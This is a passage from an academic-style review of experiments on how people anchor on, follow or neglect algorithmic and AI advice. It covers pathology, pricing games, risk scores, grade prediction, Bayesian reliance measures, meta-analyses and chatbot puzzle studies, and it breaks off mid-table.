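| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With weights like those in the first row, a specialist who estimated 20 percent and then saw the AI's estimate of 40 percent would raise the estimate to about 30 percent, crossing the 25 percent threshold. If the AI was wrong, the laboratory might run a test that could not work.

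The AI reduced the specialists' typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. But in 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, a specialist crossed the threshold to agree with it, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38, or 7 percent of the 560. Specialists abandoned a correct answer 19 times with the limit and 19 times without it, but the resulting errors were larger with the limit, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

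However, no group assessed the images twice without the AI, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed anyway. Suppose an image contains 30 percent tumour cells. A pathologist estimates 20 percent the first time and would estimate 28 percent on a second, unaided look two weeks later. If the AI's estimate is 32 percent, the pathologist seems to have moved two thirds of the way towards it, even if they never looked at it. When the AI is accurate, a second unaided look will often move the pathologist's estimate towards the AI's.

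The same problem affects the last two rows of the table. The AI is more likely to be closer to the truth than the specialist when the specialist's first estimate was unusually poor. A second attempt would probably have been better, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate, even without the AI's advice. Some of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30 would therefore appear even if the specialists couldn't tell good advice from bad, though perhaps they partly could.

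It may also explain part of the effect of time pressure. Hurried first estimates were less accurate, and erratic first estimates are worse predictors of what the same person will say later. The fitting method would then give the first estimate less weight and the AI more, even if the time limit had not changed how people used the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also measured reliance with a second formula, which divides the size of a specialist's change by that change plus the remaining distance to the AI. By this measure, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. But the formula ignores the direction of the change. A specialist who went from 20 percent down to 10 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 40 percent would score 0.25, the same as one who had moved a quarter of the way towards it. Time limits did not strengthen anchoring in the general-knowledge experiments by Röseler and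 his colleagues. The pathology result doesn't settle whether time pressure strengthens anchoring, but it is a reason to test the question again with a proper comparison group.

More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. On a four-step scale of experience, each step up was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the second measure. Rosbach and colleagues regard experience as protection against anchoring but acknowledge that it may also lead people to neglect accurate advice, as the national security professionals did.

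### Prices that start too high

An algorithm's output can also be wrong in the same direction every time. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) examined this in two market games, partly because of the RealPage case. RealPage is an American company whose software recommended rents to many large landlords and allegedly helped them raise rents together without agreeing directly.

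In the first game, 107 people played ten rounds as competing firms. In each round, groups of three chose prices between 10 and 100. The firm with the lowest price earned that price, and the other two earned nothing. Any price above 10 can lose to a slightly lower one, so competition should gradually drive prices towards 10. Some players received recommendations described as coming from an algorithm trained on past data. These were actually random numbers averaging 55, far above a sensible price. Some players got a recommendation of their own, some shared one with their competitors, and some got none.

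Players without advice opened at a price of about 31. Those with individual advice opened almost 7 points higher, a little over a quarter of the way from 31 to 55. This is weak evidence, since the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (the two-sided p-value is 0.096). Shared advice made no statistically significant difference to opening prices.

The effect did not last. Players saw after each round that high prices lost, and prices fell to about 20 with individual advice and 17 with shared advice, while the average without advice remained around 33. According to Rebholz and colleagues, a few players without advice kept that average up by naming very high prices, apparently to invite the others to cooperate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that inflated advice is good for customers.

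The recommendations still had some influence after the average price had fallen. Players with individual advice went above the recommended price in only 3.6 percent of their decisions, compared with 10.8 percent when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the recommendations between rounds to estimate the rate expected by chance. With shared advice, the rate was 2.6 percent, compared with 6.1 percent by chance. Players seem to have treated the recommendation as a ceiling. Measuring the average pull towards the recommendation would miss this, because players avoided some prices without moving the rest closer to it.

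In the second game, the effect of bad advice lasted longer. Players in groups of three each ran a firm and chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. The more a group produced in total, the lower the market price. Each firm's competitive output was 24.75 units, but all three would earn more if each produced only 16.5. After the first round, the algorithm calculated each player's best response to the other firms' last decisions and recommended that amount, but for one set of players the researchers subtracted 8.25 units from the recommendation. By the end, these players were producing about 21 units each, compared with about 28 in groups without advice, and making higher profits. In a real market, their lower output would have meant higher prices for customers.

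Players in the first game earned nothing in rounds when they followed the advice and a competitor undercut them. In the second, following the advice was profitable as long as the others held back too. The difference suggests that people will abandon a misleading number when they quickly suffer for using it. Judges and pathologists rarely get such quick and clear feedback. It is also debatable how much of the effect in these games was anchoring. Players may follow a recommendation because they expect competitors to follow theirs, which is a sensible reason and not an inability to ignore a number.

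### Seeing the output first or judging first

In the television and recidivism experiments, people saw the output before they gave any judgement, whereas in Logg's experiments they gave their own judgement first. The anchoring index of 0.57 for risk scores is higher than any of Logg's weights of advice. This comparison can't show whether seeing the output first increases its influence, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants, quality of advice and measure of influence.

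The pathology experiment falls between the two designs. The specialists had judged every image two weeks earlier, and they saw the AI's estimate while judging it again. Few can have remembered their first answers, so those answers would have been weak anchors.

The theories disagree about whether it matters if people make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's output. If people start from the first number they have and adjust too little, their final answer will stay close to their own estimate when they judge first and close to the output when they see it first. Selective accessibility also predicts a difference, because people who judge first have already searched their memory without being influenced by the output. If people treat the output as a hint, order should matter little, because they can combine it with the same knowledge either way.

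A fair test would randomly assign people to see the algorithm's output either before or after they formed their own estimate, with the same cases and outputs in both groups. It would also have to vary the outputs within each group and compare the final answers, because the weight of advice cannot be calculated for people who never gave a first estimate. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyone made an initial judgement first. In spring 2024, participants formed a judgement about a pension portfolio and then received an AI's recommendation, which the researchers varied. Most participants moved in the recommended direction, but they kept considerable weight on their initial judgement and often made other changes that the AI had not suggested. Their final portfolios therefore differed by less than the recommendations did.

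Even if judging first does weaken the pull, the effect on accuracy depends on which of the two numbers is better. In Logg's experiments, people would have done better to move further from their own first answers. (Whether asking for a person's own answer first works as a safeguard is a separate question.)

### Whether AI advice can loosen another anchor

A person's own first guess or last year's figure can be a bad anchor, and an accurate algorithm might help people move away from it. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, tested this idea with business students in South Korea. Over about two months, each student rated the credit of 30 companies on a 20-point scale. After each rating they saw an AI's rating, and they could revise their own only if they first answered "yes" to a question about accepting the advice.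 In one experiment, 122 students had only facts about each company. In the other, 135 students also saw the company's score from the previous year.

The students accepted the advice in 2,520 of 7,710 cases, or about a third. They accepted it more often when it was further from their own rating. Each additional point of disagreement raised the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points without the previous year's score, and by about 5 with it. But among students who accepted the advice and changed their rating, those who had disagreed more with the AI tended to move a smaller share of the way toward its rating.

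The AI was more accurate than the students, and those who moved their ratings further towards the AI's gave more accurate ones. So its advice could correct a poor first estimate, but mostly it didn't, because the students usually chose not to change their ratings. The procedure probably contributed to this, since answering "no" kept the first rating and saved the effort of choosing a new one, whereas participants in Logg's experiments had to enter a second estimate in any case.

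The effect of the previous year's score is less clear. According to the abstract, people depended less on their initial estimates when they had a second anchor, but the detailed results don't fit this easily. Students with last year's score accepted the AI's advice in 30 percent of cases, against 36 percent for those without it. When they did accept the advice, disagreement reduced their relative movement towards the AI by more than it did for the other students, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had predicted.

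The experiments also did not measure how strongly last year's score anchored the students in the first place. That would have required showing some students a high score and others a low score for the same company, then checking whether the AI's advice narrowed the gap between the two groups. For about half the students, the AI had also learned from users' own initial ratings. Advice that already reflects people's first estimates tends to agree with them, which makes it less useful for correcting an anchor.

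## When following an algorithm is an error and when it is reasonable

People who move their judgement towards an algorithm's output may move it too far, not far enough or the right distance. Telling these apart requires a standard for how much weight the output deserves. Probability theory provides one, and some researchers have used it to define anchoring precisely. But the right weight depends on how accurate people believe the algorithm is, and many experiments do not measure that belief.

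### A formula for weighing an algorithm's answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, start from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass or fail a course, with some facts about the student and an AI's prediction to go on. The odds of a pass are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure, and the rule gives them as a product:

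*odds of a pass = prior ratio × evidence ratio × AI ratio*

The prior ratio is the odds of passing for students in general. The evidence ratio is how common facts like these are among students who pass, compared with students who fail, and the AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's prediction. If the AI is correct for 85 percent of the students in each group, it predicts "pass" for 85 percent of those who pass and 15 percent of those who fail, so the ratio for a "pass" prediction is 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7.

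Suppose that passes and failures are equally common, that the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, and that an AI that is right 85 percent of the time predicts "pass". The odds of a pass are 1 × ⅓ × 5.7 = 1.9, or about 65 percent. A person who would have answered "fail" without the AI should now answer "pass". If the AI is right only 60 percent of the time, its prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 5.7, which gives odds of 0.5, and the person should stay with "fail". In this example, the AI's prediction should change the answer only if its accuracy is above 75 percent.

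To describe people who depart from the rule, Rastogi and colleagues give each ratio an exponent:

*odds of a pass = (prior ratio)ᵞ × (evidence ratio)ᵅ × (AI ratio)ᵝ*

An exponent of 1 leaves a ratio as it is, a larger one exaggerates it, and 0 removes its influence. Anchoring on the AI means β (beta) is above 1. If γ (gamma) is above 1, people cling to what they already believed, which psychologists call confirmation bias. With the 60 percent AI, a β of 2 raises the AI ratio from 1.5 to 2.25 and the odds of a pass from 0.5 to 0.75. The person gives the AI too much weight but still answers "fail", and would switch to "pass" only with a β above 2.7.

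The formula treats the facts and the AI's prediction as separate pieces of evidence, but the AI has often worked from the same facts. Its prediction then adds information only insofar as the AI interprets those facts better than the person does, and multiplying the ratios counts some of the evidence twice. The definition of anchoring is also narrower than the psychology behind it. Rastogi and colleagues treat selective accessibility, the search for facts that fit a number, as a distortion of the evidence ratio, so someone could anchor in the way Strack and Mussweiler proposed and still have a β of 1.

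### Predicting grades against the clock

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time would weaken anchoring, as the resource-rational model implies. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether real students had passed or failed, using ten facts such as absences, past failures and parents' education. Participants first practised on 15 students, seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each guess. To induce anchoring, the researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate and picked practice students for whom this was true. The AI's real accuracy on new students was 66.5 percent.

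Participants then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers reversed correct predictions for eight of these students, so 58.3 percent of the predictions shown were accurate. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

People disagreed with 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25 seconds. Each additional second raised disagreement by about 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the effect could be very small. The extra time did not simply make people disagree more in general, because their disagreement with the other 28 predictions stayed at around 10 percent however long they had.

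Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time helps people adjust away from the anchor, but it also helps them read the ten facts about a student. A participant who has taken in more of the facts has stronger evidence against a reversed prediction, which makes the evidence ratio in the formula more extreme. They will then reject the prediction more often even if β, the weight they give the AI, stays the same.

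In a second experiment, the team tried to give people the extra time where it would help most. If an anchor helps when the AI is right and harms when it is wrong, that is on the predictions most likely to be wrong. An AI can estimate which ones these are by calculating its confidence in each prediction. The researchers trained a weaker AI without three useful facts that participants could see, including how many hours a student studied. They again told people it was 85 percent accurate, although it was right only about 60 percent of the time, and asked 479 people to judge 40 students each.

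| Group | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same times, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. A wrong prediction clearly made people more likely to misjudge that student, and extra time alone barely helped. Accuracy on those students improved when people could also see that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the confidence without the special timing, so the experiment can't show whether showing the confidence alone would have been enough.

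When the AI's predictions were high-confidence, people who had only 10 seconds agreed with it 84 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent in the groups that had 17.5 seconds on average. This is also evidence against a simple effect of time, because if hurry strengthened anchoring, the group with less time should have agreed more often. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that this group came to distrust the AI because it spent most of its time on the AI's weakest predictions.

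### When people believe what the experimenter tells them

Collins objects to calling any of this anchoring bias. The participants had heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had watched it perform at that level in practice. He argues that people who believe credible information and act on it are not biased, even if the experimenter designed the information to mislead them. Experimental economists generally forbid such deception, partly because it teaches participants to distrust experimenters.

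He also does not accept the drop in accuracy on wrong predictions as evidence of bias. To avoid any drop, people would have had to ignore the AI completely on the students it got wrong, without knowing which students those were. The same people did better than the unaided group when the AI was right. Groups that followed fewer wrong predictions also followed fewer correct ones, so their overall scores were almost equal.

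The example of the student with unpromising facts shows how strong this objection is. Here are three people who all see an AI predict "pass" when the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1:

| Believed accuracy of the AI | β | AI ratio after the exponent | Odds of a pass | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 5.7 | 1.9 | Pass |
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Fail |
| 60% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1.9 | Pass |

The person in the bottom row is heavily anchored, and the person in the top row is not anchored at all. Yet they give the same answer with the same confidence, and would do so for every other student, because both multiply the remaining evidence by 5.7. An experimenter can't tell them apart by counting how often they agree with the AI, and would have to ask what they believe about its accuracy, or change that belief. If both learn, and accept, that the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the unbiased person's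 odds fall to 0.8 and they answer "fail", while the anchored person's odds rise to more than 12 and they answer "pass" with far more confidence than before.

It can also be reasonable to agree with the algorithm less when given more time, as the same participants did, though Rastogi and colleagues could reply that a belief in 85 percent accuracy doesn't explain this. Someone who has had ten seconds with a student's details knows less about the student than someone who has had 25, and should rely more on an adviser they trust.

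Trusting an algorithm reasonably also doesn't protect a person from its bias. The skewed program described earlier is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, so someone who knows only that figure would give its high-risk label a ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. But in group A the program labels 96 percent of the people who reoffend and 36 percent of those who don't, a ratio of 2.7. In group B it labels 64 percent and 4 percent, a ratio of 16. Suppose the other facts about a person favour "will not reoffend" by 3 to 1. Someone who trusts the 80 percent figure will predict reoffending for anyone with the label, although only group B's label is strong enough to justify it. They have reasoned correctly from what they know, with a β of exactly 1, but have still carried the algorithm's bias into their decision.

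### What people actually believe, and how far they move

People do not always believe the accuracy figure they are given. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged ages from photographs with recommendations from an AI. About half were told that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, and with every recommendation they saw how often it was right about people over 21 and people under 21. The other half were told nothing about its accuracy. Afterwards, the informed half estimated its accuracy at 68 percent on average and the uninformed half at 67 percent. The two halves also revised their judgements in much the same way. Rastogi's participants may have believed their figure more firmly because they had checked the AI against correct answers during practice, whereas these participants went straight from one photograph to the next.

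Because the AI's true accuracy is known, we can calculate how far Bayes' rule would have moved each judgement. The AI recommended "More likely Over 21" for about 83 percent of the people who were over 21 and 30 percent of those who were not, a ratio of 2.8. Among participants who had been almost sure that a person was under 21, the average probability they gave for "over 21" rose from 2.5 percent to 31.8 percent after this recommendation. Bayes' rule would have raised it only to about 7 percent. Participants who started between 40 and 50 percent raised their estimates by about 8 points, while the rule would have raised them by about 24.

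This corresponds to an exponent β of roughly 2.8 when people were nearly certain and 0.3 when they were unsure. By Rastogi's definition, the same group of people was strongly anchored on some photographs and largely ignored the AI on others. Some of the large revisions may be less irrational than they look, since a person who reports 2 percent may only mean "probably under 21". People and the AI also saw the same photographs and may have erred on the same ones, in which case the AI should get somewhat less weight than this calculation gives it. Still, no single β describes the pattern, and the exponent formula fitted the data less well than two rival rules in which people move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the recommendation.

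*Learning from an Unknown DGP* describes other work, in which Agarwal and colleagues fitted a similar formula to radiologists' judgements of X-rays and found a β below 1. The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it is the opposite of what an anchoring account would lead one to expect.

### Tests that do not depend on belief

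Some experiments can reveal an error whatever people believe about an algorithm's accuracy. One kind uses an anchor that people know to be irrelevant, like the number on the wheel of fortune. The exponent formula cannot describe this kind of anchoring, because an uninformative number has a ratio of 1, and raising 1 to any exponent still gives 1.

For an algorithm, the equivalent would be an output that people know to be random. Rastogi and colleagues cite work by Springer and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm that gave random predictions, but this isn't equivalent because the experimenters had described the algorithm as accurate.

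Another kind of test changes the order of the information. A rational judge who has seen a description and a risk score should reach the same conclusion whichever came first. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this with 531 people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania, estimated each offender's probability of a new arrest within three years, and gave a yes-or-no prediction. After 14 practice cases with the correct answers, they judged 25 offenders with the help of an algorithm's risk estimate. About half of the participants saw the estimate together with the profile. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

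The people who answered before seeing the algorithm's risk estimates gave final estimates significantly closer to them than the other group's, the opposite of what we would expect from anchoring. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups. The results surprised Fogliato and colleagues, partly because Ben Green and Yiling Chen had earlier found that people predicted better if they recorded an answer before seeing the algorithm's.

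The two groups differed in more than the order of information. Those who answered first considered each offender twice and spent about 15 minutes on the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the others. The chance to revise their answers may also have suggested to them that they should. The researchers analysed the answers as if they were all independent, although each person gave dozens, which makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. So the result does not prove that judging first strengthens an algorithm's influence, but an experiment designed to detect anchoring on an algorithm found none.

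It also showed a problem with measuring influence by counting agreement. People moved their risk estimates substantially towards the algorithm's but rarely changed a "yes" to a "no" or the reverse. Many predicted a new arrest even when they had put the probability well below 50 percent. They answered "yes" for 59 percent of offenders, while the algorithm gave a probability above 50 percent for only about 30 percent. A researcher who had recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the algorithm had little influence.

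### How often people follow, and on which cases

A person can err by following an algorithm too often, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Counting how often people accept an algorithm's errors does not distinguish these two mistakes. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate them by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choices.

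They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the algorithm's, because otherwise there is no choice to make. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person follows the algorithm. Suppose there are 100 such disagreements over yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one side is right each time. The algorithm is right in 80 percent of the 60 familiar cases but only 30 percent of the 40 unusual ones.

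| Policy | Follows the algorithm on familiar cases | Follows it on unusual cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 |
| Always follow | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Best policy | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Too often, on well-chosen cases | 60 | 20 | 68 |
| Right amount, on random cases | 36 | 24 | 52 |

Someone who doesn't look at individual cases does best by always following the algorithm, which gets 60 right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. Someone who can tell familiar cases from unusual ones can reach 76, the rational benchmark. Combining the person and the algorithm can therefore add at most 16, and the researchers express people's losses as a share of that difference.

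The person who follows the algorithm on 80 cases loses 8 correct answers, half of the possible gain. This is a reliance loss, because nobody who follows the algorithm that often could choose the cases better. The person who follows it on 60 random cases relies on it the ideal amount, and so has no reliance loss, but loses 24 correct answers by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this a discrimination loss. In this example it is the larger loss, and advising the person to trust the algorithm less would not fix it.

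Even the best policy accepts 12 wrong outputs, because the algorithm errs on a fifth of the familiar cases. Guo and colleagues do not count these as over-reliance, since they use that term only for reliance above the ideal level.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's answers to questions from the American law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

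Another was the order experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, whose two groups were equally accurate but did not use the algorithm equally well. The group that saw the risk estimate immediately could have scored slightly higher than the other group by using the better source, the algorithm or their own judgement, in every case, so an equal score was a slightly worse performance. The people who answered before seeing the estimate also had a smaller reliance loss, for both the probabilities and the yes-or-no predictions, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them see when the algorithm was wrong. Their answers also ended up closer to the algorithm's, so the people who saw the estimate immediately most likely used it too little.

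A weakness of this comparison is that it requires knowing what each person would have answered alone. The people who saw the estimate immediately never gave such an answer for those offenders, so it has to be inferred. The benchmark is also hard to calculate when nearly every case is unique. The main results use a method that gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, which exaggerates how well a real person could have chosen. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

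### Whether people follow too much or too little

Collins thinks the usual problem is too little anchoring on algorithms. He cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

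The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. A person who always accepts an AI's decision will match its accuracy, so they can do worse only by overruling it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The typical loss when the AI was better therefore came from overruling it.

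Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people AI predictions that were 73 percent accurate in two different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. At classifying pictures of birds, they were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Their figure of 0.23 may be slightly too large, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

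*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined what people did when they disagreed with an AI, which the meta-analysis doesn't show. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. (One dataset comes from the participants in Fogliato's experiment who answered first.) When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

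The AI disagreed with the person in 34 of every 100 decisions, and was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. People switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. At these rates, they would answer about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with 13 if they never switched and 21 if they always did. They accepted good advice more often than bad, but the difference was far too small to justify rejecting most of the advice.

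Berger and colleagues conclude that people both took too little advice and were poor at telling good advice from bad. In spotting fake hotel reviews, one AI was 87 percent accurate and people were barely better than chance, so accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were 88 percent accurate and the AI 84 percent, so they could gain much only by choosing better when to take its advice. These figures describe people who had already given the researchers a first answer. People who haven't committed to an answer may give up their own view more easily, although Fogliato's experiment found no sign of this.

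Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also be unusual, since they supplied fewer than a tenth of the results. Still, the pattern matches the one found in 2024.

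People in experiments may misjudge when to trust an AI partly because of how researchers run the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn when they could rely on the AI. Where people did find out whether decisions had been correct, the person and AI together tended to do better. When the AI also explained its answers, the two together tended to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone if people received this feedback, but to do worse than the better of the two if they did not. The experiments also differed in other ways, so these results do not prove that feedback was the cause. Still, a person who never learns which of an AI's answers were wrong is unlikely to work out where it tends to fail.

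## How two-system theories explain accepting an algorithm's answer

People sometimes accept wrong answers from an AI that they could have caught with a few seconds of checking. Two-system theories propose that this happens because people often never start to check.

### A default that stands unless something seems wrong

According to a theory Jonathan Evans set out in 2006, people accept the result of fast thinking by default and reason analytically only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. This analytic reasoning, or System 2, can then endorse the default or override it, as Shaw and Nave explain in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026).

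Suppose someone asks a chatbot a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The chatbot answers "10 cents". System 1 supplies the person with a default, which may be a rule of thumb about the source ("the machine is usually right") or their own quick answer. For many people, that quick answer is also 10 cents. The default stands unless something seems wrong, in which case the person can work out that a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

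People can go wrong here in several ways. They may notice nothing odd, notice something but not bother to work it out, or try to work it out and fail. All of these look the same to a researcher who only counts accepted errors. (People may also register a conflict without being aware of it.)

Accepting the answer can be sensible under the default account. If a machine is right 95 percent of the time, someone who checks every answer spends most of their effort confirming correct ones.

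### Motivation and ability

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed a similar idea about persuasion in the 1980s. Their elaboration likelihood model concerns how much people think about the arguments in a message, which they call elaboration. People who are both motivated and able to think about the arguments are influenced most by how good those arguments are. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely more on simple cues, such as whether the source is an expert.

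In an experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman published in 1981, students heard a proposal to make a final exam compulsory for graduation. When students thought the exam might start the following year, strong arguments persuaded them much more than weak ones. For those who thought it was ten years away, it mattered more whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class.

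In this model, "an AI said so" is a cue. The model predicts that people will evaluate the answer itself, instead of relying on the cue, when the answer matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to judge it. It also predicts that thinking harder makes people more sensitive to the quality of an algorithm's reasons, not simply more sceptical. A bare risk score comes with no reasons, so a judge who wants to think harder about it has to find information elsewhere.

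Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested one implication. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

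People were no better at telling true claims from false ones when the adviser had always been wrong than when it had always been right, although they should have been if a bad record makes people think harder. Arguing for the truth helped the always-wrong adviser no more than the always-right one, and on one of the two measures it helped significantly less.

There is better evidence that ability matters. In an exploratory analysis of all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers arguing for the truth had almost no advantage among people who had been 50 percent sure of their first answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90 percent sure. The main reason was that people who had started with the right answer were much harder to persuade if they were more confident, while confidence made less difference among people who had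 started with the wrong answer. Knowing something about the subject probably helped people test what the AI told them.

### How accepting differs from adjusting

Anchoring and the default account both predict that people's judgements end up closer to the algorithm's output. But an anchor typically moves a judgement part of the way towards that output, whereas people accept or reject a default as a whole.

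Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that a tissue sample contains 20 percent tumour cells. If anchoring moves the estimate 40 percent of the way towards an AI's figure, an AI estimate of 30 percent raises it to 24 percent, and an absurd one of 90 percent raises it to 48 percent. On the default account, the pathologist accepts 30 percent unchanged but rejects 90 percent because it clashes with what is visible on the slide, and returns to about 20. The pathologist's final error is therefore larger on the default account than under anchoring when the AI is moderately wrong, but smaller when it is wildly wrong.

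The anchoring and default accounts also differ on which outputs can influence people. The default account can't explain why the wheel of fortune changed people's estimates, since nobody has a rule that wheels are usually right. But a default can be a word such as "reject", which leaves a person nothing to adjust. If someone examines an output and decides it is worthless, anchoring predicts that it will still influence their answer, whereas the default account predicts that it will not.

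An average such as the tumour specialists' weight of 0.44 cannot show which process produced it, so researchers would have to look at the individual answers. The Korean business students accepted an AI's credit rating more often when it was further from their own. This fits poorly with the idea that disagreement prompts people to check the AI's answer and then reject it, although students whose rating nearly matched the AI's had little reason to change theirs.

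### A chatbot that was right or wrong at random

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied people's acceptance of an algorithm's answers using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Like the bat-and-ball puzzle, each has a tempting wrong answer. Their experiments test the default account better than they test anchoring, because someone deciding between 5 cents and 10 cents has no reason to answer 7.5.

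Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions, assigned at random for each puzzle, made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, which together with a small additional online sample covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. The 238 with one got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent right when it was set to give wrong ones. The last two figures include puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong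 ones.

People would have made many of those errors without the chatbot, because its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. The published figures imply that people who had the chatbot but did not consult it on a puzzle were right about 45 percent of the time, much like the group without one. So there is little sign that people consulted it mainly on puzzles they would have got wrong. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who looked it up followed it about 80 times in 100, but they would have got about 54 of the same 100 puzzles wrong on their own. The chatbot therefore added roughly 26 errors per 100. That is still a large effect, but about a third of what a reader might first infer from the figure of 79.8 percent.

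Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong advice. Some increase was justified, because the chatbot's right answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt. Averaging the two accuracy figures gives about 51 percent, which is about 5 points above the group without a chatbot, but confidence rose by about twice as much.

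### Hurry, money and feedback

If people accept wrong answers because they do not stop to think, giving them less time should make them accept more wrong answers. In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random, and about half had 30 seconds per puzzle. About half of the 450 people in the third experiment earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

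The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The chatbot columns include only people who consulted it at least twice, while the column without the chatbot includes everyone.

| Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
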